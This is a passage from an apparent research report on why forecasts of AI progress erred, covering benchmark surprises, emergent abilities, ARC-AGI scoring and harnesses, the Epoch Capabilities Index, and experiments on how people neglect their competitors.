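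More recent expert forecasts about programming have also been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a November and December 2025 survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, about five years earlier than forecast.

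But that set had only 15 problems. A score of 33% means five correct solutions, and 14% means about two, so the experts' error for 2026 was three problems. A reader of the report also pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to the problems already solved. The benchmark's problems change over time, and a later set could be harder, but the question will still resolve at 33% or higher.

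### The direction of the errors

The first year of Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 tournament, the AI Digest survey and the LEAP programming question produced 13 median forecasts of benchmark scores. Eleven were too low, though the FrontierMath and RE-Bench forecasts were only slightly so, and those for adversarial robustness and SWE-bench Verified were too high. Many of the scores rose together because language models improved, so the 13 results are much weaker evidence than 13 independent ones would be, but they still clearly show that forecasters tended to underestimate progress.

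Forecasters have not underestimated everything about AI. Prieto examined 69 questions from a Metaculus tournament that began before ChatGPT. For each question, he found the percentile of the forecast at which the result fell. If forecasts have no bias, these percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100. Over all 69 questions they roughly did, but the average concealed errors in opposite directions. Benchmark results tended to be higher than forecasters expected, while computing power and numbers of research papers tended to be lower.

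Some of those questions had little to do with AI progress. Those about computing power, for example, included one on the total capacity of the world's leading supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations. In the AI Digest survey, forecasters also overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. But they badly underestimated revenue, so forecasts about effects outside the laboratory are not always too high.

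Forecasters who expect very rapid progress can also overshoot on technical measures. Eli Lifland, whose MATH forecast had been far too low, later co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The group raised its estimate to 70–90% later in 2026.

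## Why progress in these subfields came in jumps

The large advances in Go, protein structure prediction, weather forecasting and mathematics each had several causes. Some made the systems better, while others only made an improvement look more sudden, such as a test that gave no credit for nearly correct answers.

| Advance | Threshold effect | Sudden rise in money or computing | General method from elsewhere | Separately held ideas combined | Infrequent measurement |
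|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015–2016 | Only in match results | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| AlphaFold, 2018 | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes, every two years |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, every two years |
| GraphCast, 2022 | No | Little | Yes | Partly | No |
| Minerva, 2022 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, over a year without a new score |
| Olympiad models, 2025 | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Yes, once a year |

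These are rough judgments, and the causes overlap. A company with more computing power can also try more combinations of ideas, for instance.

In every case, researchers used deep learning, a general method that had developed largely outside the subfield. Such a method can arrive suddenly in a subfield even if it has been improving steadily for years. Suppose specialists raise the best score in their subfield by one point a year, starting from 40%. A method from another area would score 5% in the first year if anyone tried it, then 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The best score over the five years is 40, 41, 42, 43 and 80%. The record rises by 37 points in the last year, which AI Impacts' formula would count as a jump of 36 years. Anyone who had tested the new method each year would have seen its score double every time. Dueben and Bauer's small weather network of 2018 was at the start of a similar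 rise, and was too weak to affect any record.

A sudden rise in spending brings forward progress that cheaper hardware would have allowed later. If the price of computing falls tenfold every 7.7 years, as the critics of Hanson's projection assumed, a team that spends a hundred times as much as its rivals can run programs that those rivals could not afford for about another fifteen years. The team would have to raise its spending another hundredfold to repeat the effect.

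Combining ideas produces the largest jump when each idea is of little use without the others. Infrequent measurement also makes steady progress look like jumps. If a score rises 10 points a year, a contest held every two years shows a 20-point gain. People outside the teams can't tell whether progress has sped up until the next contest.

### Sudden shifts in research topics

Researchers also take up new methods in bursts. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tracked the topics of 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model", but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 did in 2025. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Papers on reinforcement learning increased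 every year without a sudden change, from about 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025.

The conferences grew about eightfold over the whole period, so reinforcement learning's share of all papers stayed near 6%. Language models' share rose from under 4% to almost 19% in three years, which the conferences' growth can't explain.

Paper counts measure researchers' attention, not performance, and that attention partly followed the results. Google published Minerva in 2022, the year before papers on language models began to surge. Reinforcement learning contributed to AlphaGo and the Olympiad models without a similar surge in papers. The surges are also compatible with Hanson's view that research consists of many small contributions, because thousands of researchers can change subject at about the same time even if none of their papers is a large advance.

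Khanbayov and Kurban also tested whether a surge can be seen coming. They flagged a topic in 2022 if it met four conditions:

- It had first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- It had grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It had appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers a year.

They applied the rule to 223 topics. By 2025, 30 of these had at least tripled their 2022 count. The rule had flagged 71 topics, including 19 of the 30. So 27% of flagged topics at least tripled, compared with 13.5% of all topics.

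That is useful but modest, and the test was easier than a real forecast. The total number of papers more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, so a topic that tripled increased its share by only about a third. Khanbayov and Kurban set the exact thresholds with data up to 2021, but they drew the four conditions from past surges that included the rise of language models. In the 2025 data, the rule flags 126 topics, a long list for anyone trying to predict the next surge.

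### Steady improvement and sudden success

A threshold effect can produce a jump without any new method, money or change of direction. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, a system must get all of them right, and its chance of an error at each step halves every year, starting from 40%. If errors are independent and the system never corrects one, its chance of solving the problem is

(1 − *e*)^20

where *e* is the chance of an error at each step.

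| Year | Error per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 8 | 0.004% |
| 2 | 20% | 4 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 10% | 2 | 12% |
| 4 | 5% | 1 | 36% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 60% |

A straight line through the first two years' results rises by about 1.15 points a year. It gives 2.3% for the third year and 4.6% for the fifth, when the actual figure is 60%. At that pace, the system would need about fifty more years to reach 60%. A forecaster who waits until the third year and draws a line through the last two results gets 23% for the fourth year and 34% for the fifth, which is much closer but still 26 points too low. A line fitted to all three years gives only 23% for the fifth.

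By AI Impacts' formula, progress in the third year included a jump of between eight and nine years, although the error per step halved that year, as it had the year before.

A forecaster who knows that the problem has 20 steps can do much better. The twentieth root of the second year's 1.2% success rate is about 80%, so the system gets each step right about 80% of the time. The same calculation for the first year gives 60%, so the error rate per step has halved. But the first year's success rate of 0.004% is only about one success in 27,000 attempts. On a benchmark of 100 problems, the score would almost certainly be zero, and the forecaster couldn't use it to estimate the first year's accuracy per step.

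### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers disagree about how many sudden improvements in language models are threshold effects. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted such an ability.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) lists dozens of abilities that appear in larger models but not in smaller ones. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on two- and three-digit arithmetic, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. These results compare models of different sizes, but they lead to jumps over time when a company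 releases a model much larger than earlier ones.

When scores stay flat as models grow, researchers can also misjudge the cause. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change.

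Techniques can have thresholds too. Having models write out their steps improved their answers to mathematical word problems only when the models had more than about 100 billion parameters. This helps explain why the same technique looked useless on MATH in 2021, when Hendrycks and colleagues trained models with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that the scoring rules created most of these jumps. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and an answer has *L* tokens, then

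chance of a perfect answer ≈ *p*^*L*

average number of wrong tokens ≈ *L*(1 − *p*)

These calculations produce the last two columns of the 20-step example. The number of wrong tokens falls smoothly as the model improves, while the chance of a perfect answer stays near zero and then rises quickly.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models of several sizes, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When only perfect answers counted, scores on the longer answers rose abruptly with size. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models gave perfect answers more often than chance.

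Multiple-choice tests can produce the same effect. Suppose a question has two options, and the probability a model gives the right one rises from 48% to 52%. Its grade on the question goes from 0 to 1, but its squared error falls only from 0.27 to 0.23. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored a family of Google models by squared error, and the jumps disappeared. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires a perfect answer and one that grades multiple-choice questions as right or wrong.

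Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual improvement, but they thought this did not fully explain the jumps. Later work partly supports them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked scores on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar set of questions in Chinese, as the models' error in predicting text fell during training. The scores stayed flat until the prediction error fell below a certain level, and then improved. The same pattern appeared whether answers were scored by accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or squared error, so finer measures did not remove the threshold.

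*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports another kind of break that a finer measure doesn't remove. Researchers trained models to add and tested them on numbers longer than those in the training data. The models differed only in the random values used in training, yet their results fell into two separate groups, even on a continuous measure of error. Luck in a single training run may explain some apparent jumps from one model size to the next.

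An average score can also stay flat while performance on different questions moves in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, they first got better at the easy questions and worse at the hard ones, and the two changes canceled out. Performance on the easy questions then declined, and the overall score rose sharply once models started improving on them again. Wu and Lo used the separate curves for easy and hard questions to predict where the rise would begin.

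*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The scoring rule explains most of the jump in arithmetic, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the jump on MMLU. Even where a finer measure shows gradual improvement, the jump may matter in practice, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. But a forecaster with the finer measure can anticipate the improvement.

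### ARC-AGI

Scores on ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks, have risen rapidly several times since 2024, and the size of each rise depends heavily on how people measured it. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first version in 2019. Each task has a few pairs of colored grids. The system must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, which takes a person about 30 seconds. Every task has a different rule, so memorizing old tasks helps little.

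*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that 913 teams entered a contest in 2020, and the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Such programs dominated for the next three years. Language models improved greatly in that time, but did poorly on tasks with unfamiliar rules.

In 2024, test-time training raised the best score in the contest to 53.5%. This method briefly trains a model further on the examples in each new task before the model answers. That December, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that works through many intermediate steps before answering. It scored 87.5%, according to *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough.

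Much of o3's lead came from its computing budget. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) puts o3's score at 53% after adjusting for the budget, about the same as the best contest entry. Two quite different groups had reached similar results within months of each other, both by using more computing when answering. High scores soon became cheap. By early 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 84.7% at $0.17 per task, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

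ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning, and people needed about five minutes per task. Two months later, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) listed a best score of 3.0% and treated anything below 5% as noise. Within a year, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54.2%. A threshold effect would produce this pattern on longer problems, but training on similar tasks probably contributed too. When the foundation tested another Google model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, it referred to green as 3, the code for green in ARC files. The prompt had not mentioned ARC or the code, so the model had probably seen many ARC tasks in training.

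The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can finish all the games, but the best AI score at release was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version of the test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

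The scoring formula magnifies improvements like this one. Apart from a small bonus for beating the human player, a completed level earns

(*h* ÷ *a*)²

where *h* is the number of actions that a good human player needed and *a* is the number the AI system used. A system that takes four times as many actions as the human earns 6%. If it halves its actions it earns 25%, and if it halves them again it earns 100%. The organizers also stop a system once it has taken about five times as many actions as people need, so a system that would have finished in eight times as many earns nothing. Three successive halvings can therefore raise a score from 0 to 100%. The designers chose the square deliberately, to penalize systems that solve games by trying everything.

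The result also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Another harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. With this harness, Astra scored 99.9%. It scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting turned off, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

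OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9% score and described the benchmark as saturated. On the standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Many news reports implied a rise of 92 points by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large gain for Sol from preserving its reasoning and condensing its history.

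The higher score may be the right one, since people also remember their earlier thoughts while they play, but it can't be compared with the scores from March. Even on the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months. Nobody can convert that rise into years of earlier progress, because there was no earlier trend and the four leading companies' models all scored between 0.10% and 0.50% at release.

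### A smooth index made of uneven benchmarks

The strongest evidence against sudden progress comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks to estimate a model's general ability. Its scale sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, close to three-quarters of the gap between those two models. Scores on single benchmarks jumped repeatedly during the same period.

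Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

*S*(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where *S*(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how steeply scores rise as ability increases. *S* is an S-curve that gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. A computer program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

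Benchmark scores can rise unevenly even when ability rises steadily. Suppose, for example, that ability rises by 0.5 a year, *α* is 4, and three benchmarks have difficulties of 1, 2 and 3.

| Year | Ability | Easy benchmark | Medium benchmark | Hard benchmark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 12% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 50% | 2% | 0% | 17% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 33% |
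| 4 | 2.0 | 98% | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 100% | 88% | 12% | 67% |
| 6 | 3.0 | 100% | 98% | 50% | 83% |

Each benchmark score stays near zero, gains 38 points a year for two years, and then levels off. But the rises come at different times, so the average increases by 13 to 17 points every year. Instead of averaging the scores, the index estimates the ability that would produce them, and in this example it would rise by exactly the same amount each year.

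The real trend did not have to be straight, since Ho and colleagues gave the program no information about dates. The best models' estimated ability nevertheless rose almost in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. (These units are larger than the points of the public index.)

The line bends in places. Extending it from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when all the models that set new records were reasoning models. The change that raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 therefore appears in the combined index as a small forecasting error. Ho and colleagues also found that progress roughly doubled in speed in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, their test for such changes is not very reliable, since it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on artificial data with no change in speed.

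The index is good evidence that the general ability of language models has grown without large jumps, but much weaker evidence about subfields with their own specialized systems. AlphaGo, AlphaFold and GraphCast would not affect it, because they can't be tested on coding or general knowledge. The index can also miss a jump in one skill, because the formula describes each model with a single number. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified but worse on a benchmark that uses images.

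A forecaster also can't easily use the smooth trend to predict when the next jump will come, because that requires knowing how difficult the benchmark is. When every model scores near zero, the scores give little information about how far the benchmark is beyond the models' abilities. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Forecasts based on those estimates would predict the rise in scores too late.

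### Tasks that AI systems cannot do yet

Epoch AI has also published a broader argument against extrapolation. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) accepts that past trends are often a good guide for tasks AI systems already do with some competence. For tasks they can't do at all, he argues that forecasters should instead consider how difficult the tasks are and what resources they need.

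Erdil's evidence is that people have repeatedly imagined future AI as a better version of the current kind. In 2013, the researchers Frey and Osborne wrote that what computers could do depended on whether a programmer could write down the rules, which Levy had also assumed about Go. A 2016 Harvard Business Review table of what AI systems could do at the time left out programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions, all of which were prominent uses by 2025. Erdil also names Hanson's survey as a forecast that extrapolated from past progress.

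He proposed starting instead from the human brain, which proves that a task is possible with limited resources. By his estimate, the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a person's first thirty years of learning take about 10^24 operations. The largest AI systems had passed that amount about two years before he wrote. He concluded that AI mainly lacked algorithms as good as the brain's.

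To estimate when researchers might find them, Erdil assumed that the search would take between 10^30 and 10^45 operations in total. The lower figure is a rough estimate of the computing already used, and the higher one is his upper limit for what evolution needed. He treated each tenfold increase in that range as equally likely to be enough. If total computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the fifteen tenfold increases, so the chance of success is 3 ÷ 15 = 20%. He halved this to allow for mistakes in the model, then said the true figure should be significantly higher than 10%, because engineers have options that evolution lacked.

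The result depends almost entirely on treating each tenfold increase as equally likely, an assumption nobody can check. It also applies to human-level AI in general, so it would not have helped anyone predict when ARC-AGI-3 scores would start to rise.

Erdil's criticism of extrapolation is more convincing than his alternative, but whether AI can do a task depends partly on how success is measured. In the first year of the 20-step example, the system already gets 60% of the steps right but almost never solves the whole problem. A forecast can also be accurate when the starting score is very low, as the AI Digest survey's was for FrontierMath, though partly because errors canceled out.

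## Why forecasters underestimated other groups

David Levy and AlQuraishi both underestimated the pace of progress, Levy in Go and AlQuraishi in protein structure prediction. Levy blamed himself for leaving out one man, so his error could have come from not knowing who was working on the problem. That can't explain AlQuraishi's error, because he knew DeepMind's researchers well and his date for detailed predictions was still about eight years too late.

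A forecaster can underestimate another group in four ways. He may not know that it is working on the problem. He may know this but underestimate its resources, such as money, staff and computers. He may underestimate its method. Or the advance may surprise even the group's own members, who would also have predicted a later date.

| Forecast | Probable error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Levy: Go in about 2035 | Overlooked group; method | He had not expected Hassabis to take up Go, and thought programmers needed experts to explain their moves |
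| Coulom: Go in about 2024 | Overlooked group | DeepMind's first paper on Go appeared seven months after his forecast |
| Sempere's expectations before GPT-3 | Resources | OpenAI spent more on a known method, and sooner, than he had expected |
| Specialists before the 2018 protein contest | Overlooked group | DeepMind's entry surprised AlQuraishi and many others |
| AlQuraishi: detailed protein structures in the late 2020s | Method; perhaps a surprise to its makers | He knew the team well, but it had not yet designed AlphaFold 2 |
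| Weather specialists, 2018 and 2021 | Method | They expected large networks to have the same problems as small ones |
| Hypermind: MATH in 2022 | Method; perhaps overlooked work | An OpenAI model that anyone could test scored more than they thought likely |
| Hypermind: MMLU in 2023 | Method | They predicted less than two groups' published results implied together |
| Traders: Olympiad gold in 2025 | Overlooked work; method | They took the companies' silence as a sign that nobody was trying |

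Six of the nine rows include a misjudged method, and only one includes misjudged resources. Google's wealth was well known, so people who knew that DeepMind had entered a subfield had little reason to think it was short of money.

Levy belongs in two categories because of how he made his successful chess forecast. In his HuffPost UK article, he recalled an earlier piece in which he predicted that "brute force" programs would beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Such programs get stronger largely by examining more positions, so faster computers improve them in a fairly predictable way. Levy saw no similar route in Go, which gave him a reason to expect a long wait even if he had known about DeepMind's plans.

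AlQuraishi underestimated what a neural network could do. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he wrote that in 2018 he might have said errors as small as AlphaFold 2's were impossible without molecular dynamics, which simulates the physical forces between atoms. AlphaFold 2 did not use molecular dynamics. Knowing more about DeepMind's staff or budget would not have corrected his mistake.

### How the number of groups changes the odds

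Leaving out groups can make a large difference to a forecast. If each of *n* groups has a probability *p* of solving a problem in any year, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

If three groups each have an independent 5% chance of succeeding in any given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^3 = 14% in one year and 1 − 0.95^15 = 54% over five years.

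| Number of groups | Chance in one year | Chance in five years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 23% | 13.5 |
| 3 | 14% | 54% | 4.5 |
| 12 | 46% | 95% | 1.1 |

A researcher who judged the subfield by his own group's chances would expect to wait more than thirteen years for a 50% chance of a breakthrough. With eleven similar groups working on the problem, the wait is just over one year.

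But research groups are rarely independent. They read the same papers, use similar methods and get stuck on the same obstacles. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current ideas are good enough to solve the problem. If they are, each group has a 10% chance of success each year, and if they aren't, no group can succeed. Each group still has a 5% chance in the first year, as before. But the chance that at least one of twelve groups succeeds within five years is now

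0.5 × (1 − 0.9^60) ≈ 50%

instead of 95%. For three groups, it falls from 54% to 40%. Adding more groups can't raise the chance above 50%, because they would all fail together if the ideas were inadequate.

The same reasoning makes pessimism about an old problem more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. If dozens of groups have failed for years, the problem probably needs something that none of them has. A forecaster who counted the academic groups working on protein structures in 2012 would have had good reason to expect slow progress. A new group with a different method should change the forecast more than a new group with the usual one, because the earlier failures are weaker evidence that it will fail.

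Groups also differ greatly in strength. Suppose twelve weak groups each have a 1% chance of success a year, and one strong group has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one weak group succeeds in a year is 11%, and adding the strong group raises this to 29%. A forecaster who knows only the weak groups would therefore estimate 11% instead of 29%, despite knowing twelve of the thirteen groups.

The protein contest shows how far one group can get ahead of the others. AlQuraishi wrote that the best groups, including Baker's and Zhang's, usually performed about equally well. The first AlphaFold made the best prediction for about a third of the targets in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 did so for about 90% in 2020. Counting the other groups more carefully would not have improved a forecast for 2020 much.

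### Camerer and Lovallo's experiment

Economists have studied a related mistake among people who start firms in markets that already have too many. The mistake, called reference-group neglect, is judging your prospects by your own ability while giving too little weight to the number and strength of your competitors. Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested for it in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), using a game with 12 to 16 players.

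At the start of each round, every player had $10 and learned the market's capacity, *c*, which was 2, 4, 6 or 8. The players then decided at the same time whether to enter. The *c* highest-ranked entrants shared $50, the other entrants lost their $10, and players who stayed out kept theirs. If *E* players entered and *E* was at least *c*, their combined profit was

50 − 10(*E* − *c*)

With a capacity of four, nine entrants broke even as a group, while eleven lost $20 between them.

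Each session had twelve rounds in which chance decided the ranking and twelve in which skill did. The experimenters measured skill with puzzles or a quiz about sports and current events, given after the players had made all their decisions. In half of the sessions, the invitation told people that their earnings would depend on skill, so people who thought they were good at such quizzes were more likely to volunteer.

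*Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019) describes a repeat of the experiment in New Zealand and gives the average combined profit per round in both versions.

| Sessions | Original, ranking by chance | Original, ranking by skill | Repeat, ranking by chance | Repeat, ranking by skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $16.87 | −$1.56 | $29.27 | $26.15 |
| Ordinary invitation | $19.79 | $10.83 | $25.21 | $23.75 |
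| Invitation that mentioned skill | $13.96 | −$13.13 | $33.33 | $28.54 |

In the original experiment, ranking by skill lowered the combined profit by about $9 after an ordinary invitation, equivalent to roughly one extra entrant per round. After an invitation that mentioned skill, the drop was about $27, or nearly three extra entrants. The volunteers apparently didn't consider that the other participants had come for the same reason.

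Players predicted how many people would enter each round and earned money for correct predictions. Camerer and Lovallo used these predictions to test whether players entered because they expected few others to do so. They concluded that players entered mainly because they were overconfident about their skill.

### Attempts to repeat the finding

The original experiment had included women in only two of its eight sessions, but Danková and Servátka recruited 59 women and 59 men. Ranking by skill lowered the combined profit by only about $3, a sixth of the original effect, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. The invitation that mentioned skill did not significantly increase the effect either. In a second experiment, which ranked players by how well they added numbers, the researchers again found no sign that betting on their own skill led people to enter more often.

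The quiz may be part of the explanation. Women did worse than men on the sports and current-events questions, and those who had received the invitation about skill sensibly entered less often. But the players in New Zealand also entered less than the original players when chance decided the ranking, so other differences between the two groups probably mattered too. They predicted the number of entrants accurately. In the rounds that depended on skill, they expected 6.23 entrants on average, and there were 6.26.

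Other experiments suggest the bias depends on the task. In *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, Cain, Moore and Haran (2013) gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard one. Each person then chose which score to use in a contest against others who made the same choice. Most of them (107) chose the easy quiz, where the average entrant could expect to win $2.52, compared with $5.09 for the hard quiz.

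These people knew that the easy contest would be more crowded, but they underestimated by how much. They chose it because they thought they were better than the others at the easy quiz. Of those who mentioned the amount of competition when explaining their choice, 72% had picked the contest with the higher expected winnings, compared with 44% of the rest.

In a second experiment with another 160 people, Cain and colleagues tried to make half of them think about their rivals by having them estimate the others' scores and choices before choosing a contest themselves. This made no difference. Of those who estimated first, 65% entered the easy contest, compared with 64% of those who chose first. People who think about competitors without prompting may make better choices, but prompting people to do so did not help.

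On the hard quiz, by contrast, people thought they had done worse than others. The average score was 1.9 out of 10, but people thought they had scored 4.1 and that the others had averaged about 4.6. People who find a task difficult know more about their own failures than about other people's, so they overestimate others even more than themselves. Unsolved problems in AI are hard, so if this result applied directly to researchers, they would tend to overestimate their rivals.

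### Self-selected rivals

The competitors a person meets are often stronger than average because they chose to compete. Suppose half of all groups are strong, and that 60% of strong groups but only 20% of weak ones enter a subfield. Then

0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%

of the entrants are strong. Someone who uses the 50% figure for all groups will underestimate them.

In *The Influence of Overconfidence and Competition Neglect on Entry into Competition*, Schüßler (2018) tested whether people make this correction. In the experiment, 189 people chose between a guaranteed payment for each problem they solved and a higher payment they would receive only if they beat an opponent. Some would face a randomly chosen person. Others would face someone who had also chosen to compete, which should have made them more cautious.

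The two groups competed at about the same rate, which Schüßler took as evidence that people had ignored the selection. This inference is weak. She estimated that facing a self-selected opponent lowered the rate by about 5 percentage points, give or take about 12, so participants may have adjusted substantially for the selection. Participants also didn't compete too often overall, since a third of them competed and competing would have paid off for 36%.

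The most useful evidence from a real market comes from Simonsohn's *eBay's Crowded Evenings*, which studies DVD auctions in October 2002. Many buyers bid shortly before an auction closes, so the closing time largely determines which buyers see the auction at the end. Bidders placed 25% of their bids between 5 and 9 p.m., but sellers scheduled 37.6% of auctions to close then. A seller who moved an auction of a single DVD from about 8 p.m. to noon could expect its chance of selling to rise by 13 percentage points and its price by about 4%.

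Convenience can't easily explain why sellers chose to end auctions in the evening, because those who paid a fee to set a different closing time ended an even larger share of their auctions then, 48%. Simonsohn also consulted 26 advice books for sellers. Most of those that recommended a closing time considered only the number of buyers, and just two warned that more sellers compete in the evening.

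Interviews with business founders gave similar results. *What Competition?* (Moore, Oesch and Zietsma, 2007) found that founders, people who had considered starting a firm, and participants in an experiment all relied mainly on their own competence and paid relatively little attention to their rivals' strength. However, *Overconfidence as a driver of entrepreneurial market entry decisions* (Chwolka and Raith, 2022) reviewed the evidence and called the effect of overconfidence on market entry "ambiguous if not irrelevant".

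Learning about other firms does not necessarily stop people from underestimating them. *Biased Calibration* (2024) studied how 971 entrepreneurs planned and found that, after seeing figures for comparable businesses, they became more convinced that they would do better than others.

### From entering a market to forecasting a subfield

People entering a market judge whether they can win, while someone forecasting a subfield has to predict the best result from any group. The same neglect can affect both judgments. Suppose a researcher's group and eleven others each have a 5% chance of solving a problem this year. If he thinks his own group has a 10% chance and forgets the others, he will forecast a 10% chance that the problem is solved. That is double his group's true chance, but if the groups are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 46%.

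However, many of the forecasters in this report had no research group of their own to favor. Levy was not writing a Go program to compete with AlphaGo, and most of Hypermind's forecasters were not building language models. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did. If favoring one's own work were the main problem, people outside AI should have made higher forecasts than people inside it.

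Players in the laboratory games also had information that forecasters often lack. Every player knew how many others were in the room and what they could win, while nobody outside DeepMind knew in 2014 how many people would work on Go. Underestimating rivals in such a game means misusing information, but forecasters who leave out a secret project may be using all the information available to them.

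The finding about self-selected rivals seems to carry over best to AI. DeepMind chose protein folding deliberately. A company that moves ten researchers to a new subfield probably has some reason to think they will succeed, such as a promising early result it has not published, so its arrival is a stronger signal than an average group's. A forecaster who treats the newcomer as average makes the same mistake as the quiz players, though the eBay and laboratory studies don't show how common this mistake is in AI.

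### Secrecy and delay

Unpublished work distorts a forecast of published scores when the delay before publication changes, or when a laboratory saves up several improvements and publishes them together. Suppose a laboratory's best system improves by two points a month and the laboratory always waits six months to publish. The public score is then twelve points behind the private one, but it also rises by two points a month, so extrapolation still works. If the laboratory shortens the delay to one month, the public score gains an extra ten points at once.

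Public models can also be a poor guide to a company's best work. OpenAI's gold-level Olympiad result in 2025 and its best protein-folding score in 2026 both came from models it had not released.

Silence is also easy to misread. In the week before the 2025 Olympiad results, the prediction market's probability of a gold medal fell from about 50% to 26% as no company announced an attempt. If silence had been the only news, that fall would have made sense only if a laboratory about to succeed would have announced its attempt in advance about 65% of the time:

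0.5 × 0.35 ÷ (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5) ≈ 26%

Here 0.35 is the chance that such a laboratory would stay silent. That looks too low, because DeepMind had kept AlphaGo's first victory secret for months and OpenAI had done the same with GPT-4's scores. Poor results from public models probably explain part of the fall.

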